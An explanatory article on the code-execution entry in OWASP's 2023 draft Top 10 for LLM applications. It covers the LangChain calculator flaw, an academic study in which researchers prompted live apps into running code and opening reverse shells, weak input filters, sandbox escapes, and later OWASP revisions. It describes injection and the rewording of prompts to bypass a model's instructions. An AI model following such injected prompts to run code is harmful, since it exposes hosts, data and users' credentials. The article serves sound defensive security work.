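# Unauthorized Code Execution in the 2023 OWASP Draft for Large Language Model Applications

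## The spring 2023 draft and its entry on code execution

Unauthorized Code Execution was the fourth entry (LLM04) in version 0.1 of the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a draft list of security risks from May 2023. It covered attacks in which someone types ordinary language into an application such as a chatbot to make the computer behind it run commands or program code. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on writing secure software. Version 0.5 of the list, dated 1 July 2023, had no entry of that name.

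A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. In *OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, a June 2023 episode of The Application Security Podcast, Steve Wilson, who produced the draft, compared ChatGPT to a phone's autocorrect working at a vastly larger scale. An LLM application is ordinary software that sends text to such a model and uses the text it returns. A shop's help page might combine the shop's instructions with a customer's question, send both to a model, and display the reply.

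That reply is only text, and it does not affect the host, the computer on which the application runs, until another program treats it as instructions. Developers often build applications that do this. An assistant that draws charts may ask the model for a few lines of Python and pass them to `exec`, a function that runs whatever code it receives. The chip maker NVIDIA called this one of the most serious problems it repeatedly found in its own security assessments, and noted that developers who start with charts sometimes go on to arithmetic, database queries and data analysis. Code that runs this way normally has the same permissions as the application, so it can read the same files, passwords and databases and send traffic over the same network. When the attacker reaches the machine only over a network, security specialists call the result remote code execution, or RCE.

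OWASP's best-known publication is its Top 10 for web applications. Jeff Williams wrote the first one, which Wilson dates to 2001, when most developers had little idea how to make a website secure. Wilson argued on the podcast that once people know the common mistakes by name, employers can train developers to avoid them and toolmakers can build scanners that look for them. An entry therefore describes a class of mistake, with examples and advice, rather than a bug in a particular product. OWASP describes the LLM list as an awareness document, mainly for the developers, data scientists and security experts who build LLM applications.

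### How Wilson made version 0.1

Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells application security tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*, he worked alone on version 0.1 over one weekend in spring 2023 because he could find no comprehensive resource on LLM vulnerabilities. On the podcast that June, he said he had written the list "just for fun" and had felt slightly embarrassed to show it to anyone.

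Wilson gives a fuller account of the writing in "The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications", a chapter of his later O'Reilly book, *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*. He recalls collecting research papers and blog posts and summarizing them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few examples from OWASP's current web list and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. He sent the result to Williams, by then his colleague at Contrast, without mentioning that it was "primarily machine generated". Williams thought it was better than most first attempts at a Top 10 and told him to propose it as an OWASP project.

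OWASP created the project's public repository on 16 May 2023 and, on 23 May, invited volunteers to a kick-off call on 31 May. About 170 people joined the call, and the working group had 260 members about a week later. The draft's main use seems to have been giving the group something to argue over from the first day. By version 0.5, the project was calling the draft the initial "straw man" list.

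The draft had ten entries:

- LLM01, Prompt Injections: crafted input that makes a model ignore its instructions or do something unintended.
- LLM02, Data Leakage: replies that reveal confidential information.
- LLM03, Inadequate Sandboxing: too little isolation between the model and sensitive systems.
- LLM04, Unauthorized Code Execution.
- LLM05, SSRF Vulnerabilities: server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker could not send directly, for instance to a database inside a company's network.
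- LLM06, Overreliance on LLM-generated Content: trust in a model's output without checking it.
- LLM07, Inadequate AI Alignment: a mismatch between the model's behavior and its intended use.
- LLM08, Insufficient Access Controls: weak checks on who may use the model and for what.
- LLM09, Improper Error Handling: error messages that expose details of the system.
- LLM10, Training Data Poisoning: tampering with the data from which a model learns.

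Several of these closely resemble entries in OWASP's lists for web applications and for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* pointed to data leakage, SSRF and access controls. The order of the ten is weak evidence of how often each problem occurred. Wilson told ReversingLabs that he expected later editions to use more data from real breaches, as OWASP's other lists do.

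Some articles attach the wrong version number to this list. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM*, published on Bright Security's website on 12 July (Chopskie, 2023), lists the ten headings above, with Unauthorized Code Execution fourth, and calls them OWASP's "first draft version (Version 0.5)". The headings are from version 0.1. In version 0.5, OWASP (2023) gave the number LLM04 to Denial of Service, which covers attacks that exhaust an application's computing resources. OWASP also said in its 2023 announcement of version 0.5 that only half of the original entries remained. The security company Trend Micro correctly reported in 2023 that a draft appeared in May and an update labelled 0.5 on 1 July, but its later page, *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, dates version 0.5 to May.

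OWASP's own material makes this mistake easy. The July document describes itself as the "first iteration" of the list, yet it still links to version 0.1 pages, including the one for Inadequate Sandboxing. The announcement's web address is dated 4 May 2023, but its text places it five weeks after the project's launch. A reference to "LLM04:2023" can therefore mean code execution or denial of service, depending on which draft the writer used.

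### What entry LLM04 contained

Two accounts from the time preserve the substance of the entry. Michael Hill's 2023 report for CSO Online summarized all ten entries, and *OWASP Top 10 LLM risks* (Divinsky, 2023), written for the security company Vulcan Cyber and dated 29 May, paraphrased them at greater length. Neither reprints OWASP's text, but they agree closely.

According to CSO Online, the entry applied when someone used prompts in ordinary language to make an LLM carry out "malicious code, commands, or actions" on the host. Divinsky describes the attacker as exploiting vulnerabilities "in natural language prompts", which is less apt because the weakness is in the application that receives the malicious prompt.

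The entry listed three common weaknesses. The application may fail to sanitize or restrict user input, letting an attacker write a prompt that triggers code. It may also place too few limits on what the model can do. Under this weakness, Divinsky's version adds inadequate sandboxing, meaning that the environment where code runs doesn't sufficiently limit what the code can reach. Finally, the developer may have accidentally exposed system functions to the model.

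The entry then gave two attack scenarios. In the first, an attacker writes a prompt that gets the model to issue a command launching a reverse shell, a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, giving the attacker a command line on that machine. The attacker can then type further commands without using the model. In the second, a configuration mistake lets the model use a system-level API, an interface for operations such as starting programs or changing files, and the attacker manipulates the model into using it for unauthorized actions.

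CSO Online listed two remedies and Divinsky four:

1. Validate and sanitize user input before the model processes it.
2. Sandbox the model's environment and restrict its capabilities.
3. Audit the environment and its access controls regularly.
4. Monitor and log interactions with the model, so that staff can detect and investigate misuse.

The entry's scope was wider than its title, which taken literally would exclude half of the examples. The word "actions" in the definition covers cases where the attacker supplies no code. In the second scenario, for example, the attacker misuses a function that somebody else wrote and the developer left accessible.

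### Where the entry overlapped with its neighbors

LLM04 combined a way in (the prompt), a set of missing safeguards (input checks, limits, isolation) and a result (code runs on the host), which security work usually keeps apart. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit, separates them. It lists prompt injection as the weakness and "Execute Unauthorized Code or Commands" as one possible consequence, with remote code execution (RCE) as the danger where a developer has connected the model's output to a code interpreter. The OWASP draft had other entries for prompts and safeguards, so LLM04 inevitably overlapped with them.

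The entry on code execution, LLM04, overlaps almost entirely with the one on prompt injection, LLM01. LLM01 covered crafted prompts that make a model "perform unintended actions", which would include opening a reverse shell for an attacker. Divinsky already raises code execution under LLM01, warning that prompt injection can produce harmful code when a system runs code that a model has written from user input. Divinsky's examples of systems at risk are Auto-GPT and ChatGPT plugins, two early ways of letting a model operate other software.

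The wording of LLM03, inadequate sandboxing, is even closer to that of LLM04. In Divinsky's paraphrase of its second scenario, an attacker exploits the model's unrestricted system-level access to make it execute unauthorized commands on the underlying system. This is nearly the same as LLM04's scenario of a misused API. DevSecOps Guides' *LLM*, a third-party coding guide based on the draft, illustrates the two entries with similar faulty programs. The program for LLM03 runs user input as a shell command, while the one for LLM04 runs it as Python. Neither calls a language model. One guide is weak evidence of how readers in general understood the draft, but its examples suggest that the draft gave little basis for distinguishing the two entries.

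SSRF at least has a different target from LLM04, since the attacker wants a request sent to another service rather than something done on the host. The scenarios are still similar, because LLM05 also describes a configuration mistake that opens a restricted API to the model, and an attacker who manipulates the model into misusing it. The two kinds of attack can also be stages of a single chain, because code running on a server can send requests from that server. On the podcast, Wilson described such a chain, in which someone tricks the model into executing code and, if it is connected to the company's databases, asks it to find other databases on the network.

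The remedies repeat most of all. The table sets out Divinsky's lists for the four entries.

| Remedy | LLM01 Prompt injection | LLM03 Sandboxing | LLM04 Code execution | LLM05 SSRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate and sanitize input | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox the model and restrict its access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit and review regularly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor and log interactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
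| Filter by context and encode output | Yes | No | No | No |
| Update and fine-tune the model | Yes | No | No | No |

LLM04 and LLM05 listed the same four remedies. This did little harm to developers who wanted a checklist, since they would find the same precautions in either entry. But the draft had no rule for classifying an incident that fit several entries. If a prompt made a chatbot open a reverse shell on its server, a security team could file the incident under LLM01 because of how the attacker got in, under LLM03 because nothing contained the command, or under LLM04 because of the outcome. LLM07 covered the case of a misaligned system-administration assistant executing harmful commands with no attacker involved.

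Wilson's method may account for some of the repetition. A model filling in the same template under ten headings, some of them close to headings in the web list it had as a pattern, could easily repeat the same weaknesses and remedies. This inference is weak, because a person drafting ten entries in a weekend might have repeated himself just as much. Entries also overlapped in version 0.5, which had more than 100 contributors but still defined one entry, insecure output handling, as a type of prompt injection.

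The entry also left out a step in the attack. In the first scenario the prompt "instructs the LLM to execute a command", but a model only produces text. A shell or an interpreter executes the command because a developer connected it to the model's output. Restricting the model's capabilities might mean removing that connection. For applications that need the connection, LLM04 recommended input checks before the model, a sandbox around it, and audits and logs to catch what got through. It did not recommend checking the model's output before running it or asking a person to approve the command, although elsewhere the draft advised developers to filter output to prevent data leakage and encode it to prevent prompt injection.

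## How a prompt could make a 2023 application run code

The step missing from LLM04, the connection between a model's output and a program that executes it, was often there for a good reason. Language models can struggle with calculations, so developers had the model write a short program for the sum and let the computer run it. A calculator application of this kind works in four steps:

1. The user types a question. The application inserts it into a prompt template, a fixed block of instructions asking for Python code that solves a maths problem, and sends the whole text to the model.
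2. The model returns text in the form of Python code.
3. The application passes that text to a Python interpreter, the program that carries out Python code.
4. The host runs the code with the application's permissions, and the application shows the user the result.

Suppose a user tells the application that a shop has 12 boxes of 24 pencils and sells 30 pencils, then asks how many are left. The model returns `print(12 * 24 - 30)`, the interpreter runs it, and the user sees 258. If the interpreter didn't run the code, the user would see only the line of code.

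Suppose the user asks for a program that prints the time on the server's clock. The request isn't arithmetic, but the model receives the template and the request as one continuous text and may follow the request instead of the template. If it does, it returns two lines of Python, one that loads a date-and-time library and one that prints the current time. The interpreter doesn't check whether code is arithmetic, so it runs both.

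The time of day is harmless, but the answer came from the host, and a Python program that can load one library can usually load others, including those that read files, start programs and open network connections. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on the technology's risks for industry and public authorities, uses nearly the same example, in which an attacker gets a maths application to encrypt a connected database or reveal its contents. Applications that pass the model's output to a shell have the same problem, though the model writes system commands instead of Python.

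### The flaw in LangChain's calculator

LangChain, a popular open-source library of parts for building LLM applications, included a calculator that worked this way. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes the flaw as a misplaced trust boundary, the line beyond which software treats data as safe. The design relied on the template to restrict the model to code for maths problems, so the calculator ran the model's output in a full Python interpreter. NVIDIA's testers phrased their input as an order instead of a maths problem. The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, produced the code they wanted, and LangChain ran it and displayed the contents of a file.

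The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws in particular products. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), published on 5 April, covers LangChain up to version 0.0.131. The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker could use it over a network, without an account or another person's help, and could read, change or destroy whatever the application could reach. The score measures potential damage, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" when it assessed the flaw in February 2025.

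According to NVIDIA, the problem became public on 30 January, when someone outside the company reported it on LangChain's GitHub page. Two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not yet dealt with it. *Top considerations for addressing risks in the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023), from the security company Snyk, instead credits Jason Liu with disclosing the flaw on 5 April, the date of the CVE entry. NVIDIA's chronology is more detailed, and several people found the flaw independently, so Liu was probably one of them but not the first.

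The repair took several attempts. A contributor first proposed replacing `exec` with `eval`, which evaluates only a single Python expression. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, an account of a security review by the firm Include Security, calls this almost as bad as the original problem. The change stopped some known attacks, but a single expression can still start a system command. Other contributors suggested sandboxes. According to a later report on GitHub, the developers ran into technical obstacles with sandboxes and instead passed the model's output to `numexpr`, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. NVIDIA dates the fix to version 0.0.141, while the security company Safety lists 0.0.142.

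This was a sensible repair because a calculator doesn't need a full programming language. It kept the chain but put a much less capable program at the end. However, Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that `numexpr` itself passed its input to `eval` without checking it, so a carefully written "expression" could still run code. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched version. The same mistake reappeared in 2024 in another LangChain maths component. According to Safety's *langchain-experimental*, that component sent untrusted input to a symbolic algebra library, which also used `eval` internally.

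Features that needed general-purpose code, such as answering questions about a spreadsheet, had no equivalent repair. On 31 July 2023, LangChain (2023) moved every component that had led to a CVE entry into a separate package for experimental code. The move served as a warning to developers but did not make the code safe. Include Security later examined the component for querying data tables and found that vulnerability databases listed a fixed version as the remedy, although the developers had only moved the code and the flaw was still fully exploitable. A December 2025 release of the package still carries a warning that parts of it may be dangerous outside a sandbox (LangChain, 2025).

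### How many applications had the problem

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for the same kind of flaw across the software of the time. An early version reported 13 flaws in six frameworks (libraries like LangChain). The final version, from 2024, covers 11 frameworks and reports 20 flaws, with at least one in every framework except Auto-GPT.

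Their tool, LLMSmith, works backwards from functions that run code, such as `exec` and `eval`, tracing the chain of calls until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. If an application lets its users control the input to that function, a prompt may be able to reach the code-running function. The tool found 51 of these call chains. The researchers checked them by hand and found that 44 allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code. A prompt could trigger 17 of the 20 flaws, although for 11 of those it had to be worded to get round the model's instructions or safety features. The other three required a file that the application would load or a direct request to an API.

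The researchers then tested 51 live web applications. They found 24 by searching GitHub for code that used one of six functions they knew to be vulnerable. They found the other 27, whose code was mostly unavailable, by searching application directories and social networks for keywords such as "data analysis" and "csv".

LLMSmith put each application through a series of increasingly serious tests. A model with no interpreter can produce a plausible answer without running code, like the time in the clock example, so an early test required results that a model can hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length code calculated from it). If the application passed, the tool prompted it to run a simple system command, such as one that lists files. If that failed, the tool reworded the prompt to get round the model's instructions, or rewrote the code to get round restrictions in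 the interpreter. Finally, it tested whether the host could reach the internet and would download and run a script that opened a reverse shell.

| Result | Applications, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Appeared able to run code | 20 |
| Ran the researchers' code | 16 |
| Opened a reverse shell | 14 |
| Allowed full administrator control | 4 |

Another application let the researchers run their own database commands, bringing the number with an exploitable flaw to 17. Of the 34 they could not exploit, 13 were broken and ten could not run code at all. Only two had measures specifically to contain the code.

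The sample's rate of one third is high, but it is a poor estimate for LLM applications in general because the researchers looked for applications likely to be vulnerable. They found an exploitable flaw in 14 of the 24 applications they chose for using a known vulnerable function, and in three of the other 27. Of the 20 applications that appeared able to run code, 16 ran the researchers' code. This figure is more telling, because it means most developers who built this feature in 2023 did not protect it effectively.

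These historical results cover frameworks that have since changed and small web applications, some of them experiments. Later assessments by NVIDIA confirm that this type of flaw persisted. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 flaws in software that uses language models and tested how well LLM-based methods could repair them. Researchers have also built newer tools, including some for agents, that look for routes from untrusted text to a dangerous function.

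### Filtering the prompt

The draft's first remedy was to check user input before it reached the model. The sample code for LLM04 in DevSecOps Guides doesn't show how to do this, because neither of its programs contains a model. The "noncompliant" program is open to ordinary code injection, a problem much older than LLMs. The "compliant" one rejects input that contains one command for deleting files and sends everything else to a shell. A user could get past this check by writing the command slightly differently or choosing another one. DevSecOps Guides does tell developers to add further checks, but a developer who copied the example would have let every user run shell commands on the server.

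In an LLM application, an input filter examines the prompt rather than the code that the model generates from it. The guide's sample filter for LLM01, prompt injection, accepts only letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks, which would block most Python typed directly into the prompt. A plain English request for the server's time would pass, and the model would then add the brackets and other symbols when it writes the code.

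A list of forbidden requests doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues point out that many different prompts can lead to the same code, and Snyk considers it impossible to list every input an attacker might use. The attacker's text may also be in a web page or document that the model reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA traces the difficulty to the fact that a prompt combines commands and data in a single stream, which the model can't reliably separate, whereas conventional software can keep the two apart.

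A filter for English has to handle far more variation than a filter for program code, which has a strict grammar, and even code filters have a poor record. Another LangChain component, PALChain, solved word problems by running Python from the model, and its developers added a check for dangerous code. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) reports that the check could be bypassed because it did not forbid `import`, Python's standard command for loading a library. The developers fixed that, but within five months GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) listed eight built-in Python names that bypassed the new check.

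Input checks still help somewhat. Seven of the 16 applications that ran the researchers' code did so in response to a direct request, so even crude checks might have stopped the simplest attacks. Long prompt templates sometimes protected applications by accident, because the model gave less weight to a short malicious request among many instructions, but rewording the request usually overcame this. Strict limits on what users can enter can work better, and they protected three applications in the study. However, such limits can also remove the need for a language model, as in a calculator that accepts only digits and arithmetic signs.

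### Sandboxing the code

Sandboxing, the draft's other main remedy, limits what the code can access when it runs. It does not prevent the first two steps, in which the attacker's text reaches the model and the model writes the code.

The draft recommended sandboxing the model's environment, which could lead a developer to isolate the wrong component. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the application used OpenAI's model over the internet, while the interpreter ran on the same host as the application. The interpreter needed the sandbox, because isolating the model would not have protected the host.

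*Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, a developer's blog post from July 2023, describes how one such sandbox works. The untrusted code runs in a separate process and cannot open files or network connections itself. It has to send each request to a trusted program outside the sandbox, which allows or refuses it. The sandbox also limits memory and processor time. A calculator running in it could still do arithmetic, but a request to read the server's passwords would fail.

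Blocking executed code from writing to the application's files or contacting an outside server would have prevented the worst results in Liu and colleagues' study. On a local copy of one application, they used code execution to rewrite its main file. The altered version gave other users false answers and copied the API keys they entered, which are the credentials for their paid accounts with a model provider.

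How much a sandbox protects an application depends on how well it is built. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about data tables, had its own sandbox that allowed only certain keywords and functions, and the researchers escaped from it using standard features of Python. Auto-GPT ran each piece of code in a Docker container, a widely used form of isolation enforced by the operating system, so the study found no exploitable flaw there. However, other researchers had already escaped from the container by overwriting its configuration file. The two protected applications in the study used Pyodide, which runs Python in the user's browser, so the code never ran on the server. Pyodide loaded slowly and offered a limited choice of libraries, and the researchers thought that few developers would accept these drawbacks.

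A sandbox also cannot protect anything that the application needs to put inside it. If code must read a customer database to analyse it, an attacker's code can read it too. The GitHub report on LangChain similarly argued that limiting the model to pandas, the data-analysis library behind several of LangChain's tools, would not be enough, because pandas can read and write files. The draft's second scenario, in which an attacker misuses a system function that the developer has exposed, is even harder for a sandbox to stop because the application allows the call.

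Neither remedy addresses the step where the application passes the model's output to the interpreter. NVIDIA now advises developers to avoid running model-written code where they can. It recommends that the application instead identify the user's intention from the model's reply and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions. For simple arithmetic, the model would return two numbers and the word "multiply", and the application's own code would multiply them. A request for the server's time would not match any permitted function. NVIDIA reserves the sandbox for applications that cannot work this way, such as those that write new analysis code for each question.

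## How the July to October 2023 versions divided the entry

Version 0.5 of the list, released on 1 July 2023, added an entry for the step that the first draft had left out. Under LLM02, Insecure Output Handling, OWASP told developers to treat the model "as any other user" and to validate its responses before passing them to backend functions, the parts of an application that run on the server. OWASP also removed the entry for Unauthorized Code Execution and divided its contents among several others. It adjusted the division in version 0.9 later that month, version 1.0 on 1 August and version 1.1 on 16 October.

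### How the working group chose ten entries

According to version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023), the group brainstormed for a month, and its members wrote up 43 distinct threats. They cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. A sub-team then revised each entry, and the public commented on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* puts the number of proposals at more than 45.

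OWASP counted five of the original entries as retained in version 0.5, but only four are easy to identify from their headings: prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. The fifth may be Insufficient Access Controls, because a new entry called Permission Issues covers a similar topic, but the text of the announcement doesn't identify it.

OWASP gave no reason for dropping Unauthorized Code Execution and reported no vote totals, either in that announcement or in the introductions to versions 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1. Members may have proposed the entry again and voted it down, or they may have written up its parts under other names.

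The most likely reason Unauthorized Code Execution lost its own entry is that it overlapped with neighboring entries. SSRF lost its entry too, and a single sentence of LLM02 mentions both attacks as possible results of an application not checking the model's output. The group seems to have decided to name entries after weaknesses instead of outcomes, though it didn't do so throughout. Denial of Service and Data Leakage are outcomes, and so is Model Theft, which joined the list in version 0.9.

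The ranking criteria may also have counted against a separate entry for code execution. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team considered how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people use LLM tools. John Sotiropoulos, a core member of the group, told the magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugin design ranked lower because it requires plugins. Code execution also depends on how the application is built, since an application that only displays replies as plain text cannot have this vulnerability. Insecure output handling affects more applications, because nearly every application passes the model's output to another program, even if that program is only a web browser.

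### Where the parts of the entry went

OWASP divided the old Unauthorized Code Execution scenario in which a prompt leads to a reverse shell between prompt injection (LLM01) and insecure output handling (LLM02). The malicious prompt belongs to LLM01, and the application's failure to check the resulting command belongs to LLM02. Version 0.5 includes a similar scenario under LLM02, in which a chatbot application passes the model's response to an internal function that executes system commands, and an attacker uses this to run arbitrary commands on the server.

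The old entry's other scenario, in which a configuration mistake leaves a system-level API open to the model, doesn't fit this summary. A check on the output might find a perfectly well-formed request to a function that the model should never have been able to use. In version 0.5, three further entries covered faults of this kind:

- Insecure Plugins (LLM10) dealt with plugins that accept free text where they should accept only specific values.
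- Permission Issues (LLM06) dealt with plugins that carry out a request without checking whether the user authorized it.
- Excessive Agency (LLM08) dealt with models that have unrestricted access to other systems.

For version 0.9, OWASP merged two entries from version 0.5 but did not say which. They were evidently Insecure Plugins and Permission Issues, because the new entry, Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07), contains material from both.

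| Part of Unauthorized Code Execution | Place in version 0.5 | Place in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A crafted prompt starts the attack | LLM01 Prompt Injections | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| A shell or interpreter runs the model's output (implied in the old entry) | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling |
| The developer exposes system functions to the model | LLM06 Permission Issues and LLM10 Insecure Plugins | LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design |
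| The model has too few limits | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM08 Excessive Agency |
| Remedy: check the user's input | LLM01 | Replaced by checks on model output (LLM02) and plugin input (LLM07) |
| Remedy: sandbox the environment | None of these entries | None of these entries |
| Remedy: audit the environment regularly | None of these entries | Partly LLM07, as testing of plugins |
| Remedy: monitor and log | None of these entries | LLM01 and LLM08, as a supplement to prevention |

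Insecure plugin design (LLM07) and excessive agency (LLM08) are easy to confuse because both concern functions that a model can call. In one of OWASP's examples, an application needs to save some of the model's output in a file, and the developer gives it a plugin that runs shell commands. Under LLM08, the mistake is the choice of plugin. Saving a file doesn't require a shell, and OWASP recommends a plugin that can only write files. Under LLM07, the mistake would be that the plugin accepts any text as a command, when it could require the file name and contents as separate values and check each one. OWASP added the shell example to Excessive Agency in version 0.9. The version 0.5 text discussed only a mailbox and a refund system, which made the entry's connection with code execution much harder to see.

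The remedies changed more than the weaknesses. The LLM01 entry in version 0.5 still recommended filtering malicious prompts. By version 0.9, OWASP had removed that advice from the entry and explained that there is no fully reliable way to prevent an attack inside the model, because models do not separate instructions from other data. It instead told developers to restrict what the model can access and to have the user approve privileged actions, such as deleting emails.

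OWASP now recommended that the application check the model's output before passing it to a backend function, and that each plugin check its own input. Version 0.9 explained that the second check is necessary because, when plugins call one another, the application may be unable to clean the text in between, or its developer may have forgotten to. This was a clear improvement on the old entry, whose only check came before the model had written anything.

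Version 1.1 mentions sandboxing under training data poisoning, as a way to keep a model from collecting unsuitable data, and under sensitive information disclosure, where OWASP treats adequate sandboxing as a prerequisite outside the entry's scope. But none of the four entries on prompts, output, plugins and agency recommends isolating the interpreter that runs a model's code. A developer who followed all four would limit the model's permissions and ask for human approval, but might still run the approved code on the main server, where the application's passwords are stored.

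### Remote code execution as an outcome

Code execution stayed in the list as a possible consequence of other faults. The entries that name it changed from version to version:

| Version | Entries that name remote code execution |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Insecure Output Handling, Permission Issues, Insecure Plugins |
| 0.9 | Prompt Injections, Insecure Output Handling, Insecure Plugin Design |
| 1.0 (slides) | Insecure Output Handling, Insecure Plugin Design |
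| 1.1 | Prompt Injection, Insecure Output Handling, Insecure Plugin Design |

Prompt injection is probably missing from the 1.0 row only because slides are brief. Versions 0.9 and 1.1 both describe an attacker who tells a support chatbot to forget its previous instructions and ends up executing code remotely. OWASP kept only the first step of this scenario in the 1.0 slides. According to version 0.9, the injection could lead to code execution when it combines with another weakness, such as insecure output filtering.

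Insecure output handling had the least stable definition of all these entries. In versions 0.5 and 0.9, OWASP called it "a type of prompt injection vulnerability" and attributed it to plugins and applications that pass on a model's output unchecked. The 1.0 slides dropped the reference to prompt injection. In version 1.1, OWASP defined the entry as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's output before other components receive it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) renames the entry but repeats that definition.

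The older wording confused prompt injection, which is an attack, with a missing check, which is a weakness in the application and can cause damage even when nobody has injected anything. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company lets users query a database by chatting with a model, a user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it. The user hasn't tricked the model, which wrote the query the user wanted. OWASP added this scenario in version 0.9, when it still defined the whole entry as a type of prompt injection.

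Version 1.1 didn't separate the two completely. Another of its scenarios for insecure output handling describes a web application that returns a malicious script to a victim's browser. The scenario begins with the application's failure to sanitize output but ends by attributing the attack to insufficient validation of prompts.

LLM02 was still the closest thing the old entry had to a successor. Its first example in version 1.1 is output that goes straight into a system shell or a function such as `exec` or `eval`, and OWASP (2023) labels that example "Remote Code Execution" in the accompanying slides. In versions 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, the entry's reference links include Snyk's advisory on LangChain, the library whose calculator ran model-written Python. The advisory is titled "Arbitrary Code Execution", which is the result of the flaw, but OWASP listed it under LLM02, which covers the cause.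 The calculator flaw fits that entry well because LangChain's developers fixed it by sending the model's output to a less capable program, not by filtering prompts.

Version 1.1 made the example more specific but dropped the scenario about system commands. In the scenario that replaced it, a model's unchecked response causes a plugin to shut down for maintenance. The other three scenarios concern stolen data, deleted database tables and a script in a browser. None of them ends with an attacker running a program or a shell command on the host, so a reader of LLM02 would learn about that danger only from the description and one line of examples.

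### Sorting by cause or by result

Sorting by cause is practical because each cause has its own fix, and often a different person has to make it. In an application that draws charts, the developer who connects the model to the interpreter can check what passes between them. A plugin's developer can restrict the values the plugin accepts. Whoever deploys the application decides which files and databases it can access. A heading such as "code execution" doesn't show which of these people made the mistake.

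Sorting by cause also avoids repetition, because one mistake can have several results. According to OWASP, unchecked output can lead to code execution or SSRF on the server, and to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser. Version 0.1 repeated the same four remedies in separate entries for code execution and SSRF. Versions from 0.5 onward gave the shared advice in one place.

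One result can also have several causes, some of which involve no prompt. In the supply chain entry of version 0.5, OWASP described an attacker who executes code through a malicious or vulnerable ChatGPT plugin. A category for every kind of code execution would have to include such cases and so repeat much of the supply chain entry. The old LLM04 was restricted to prompts, so it left them out despite its broad title.

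A heading that names the result shows how serious the problem is. "Insecure output handling" covers both a script on a web page and full control of a server, but the phrase doesn't suggest the second. OWASP partly made up for this by naming remote code execution in the one-paragraph summaries of LLM02 and LLM07. Someone who sees only the ten headings, as in a training slide or a compliance form, would miss it.

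The draft entry also gives developers who want a model to write and run code one place to look for guidance on doing so safely. Version 1.1 spreads that guidance across prompt injection, output handling, plugin design and excessive agency, and omits the sandbox.

That omission reflects the advice under LLM02, which suits applications whose output was never supposed to be code. Encoding a reply so that a browser displays it as text, without running any scripts in it, works for a chatbot but would break a Python program that the application needs to run. Validation is possible in principle, but PALChain's developers had shown how hard it is to recognize dangerous code. When an application's purpose is to run the model's code, its safety depends mostly on containment, which has no obvious place in a scheme that treats execution as the result of a missing check.

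Sorting by cause is still the better choice for a list that developers use to find and fix mistakes, and OWASP could have added sandboxing to LLM02 without changing any headings. A separate category makes the most sense for systems designed to run generated code, which were only part of what the list covered in 2023.

Shortly before version 1.1, Jason Ross, who led the work on style, started a discussion in the working group about whether to call the entries "vulnerabilities" or "risks", according to an OWASP project newsletter. A vulnerability is a weakness someone can repair, while a risk also includes the harm that may follow. Version 1.1 kept "vulnerabilities", which suits insecure output handling much better than model theft.

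### How MITRE's catalogue treats the same chain

Two entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, correspond to the first two entries in OWASP's list, and each cites its OWASP counterpart.

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, from November 2024, covers applications that build prompts in which the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Like OWASP's list after July 2023, it classifies the flaw by how the application handles the prompt and lists code execution as one possible effect, depending on the system around the model.

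MITRE rates the effectiveness of sanitizing user input as "High", although OWASP had by then removed such filtering from its advice on prompt injection. MITRE's example explains some of the difference. Its application compares two entries in the catalogue, and the fix is to accept only input of the form "CWE-" followed by a number. Such a strict rule works because the user doesn't need to write sentences. It would be useless for a general chatbot, the harder case OWASP had in mind.

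The companion entry covers applications that don't sufficiently validate what a generative AI system produces. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, from July 2024, also lists unauthorized code or commands as a consequence, but MITRE discourages using the entry to classify real vulnerabilities, warning that people may misapply it and that the root cause may be an older, well-known weakness. When an application feeds a model's output directly into a component that executes code, MITRE recommends CWE-94, Code Injection, a category for ordinary software.

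This goes further than OWASP's list, which treats running a model's output without a check as a problem specific to LLM applications. MITRE observes that many such cases look like conventional injection attacks, except that the malicious input reaches the vulnerable component through the model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which a database stores an attacker's text and the application later uses it in a command. MITRE also acknowledges that the subject is poorly understood, because AI security research has concentrated more on attacks, their effects and ways to limit them than on the underlying weaknesses.

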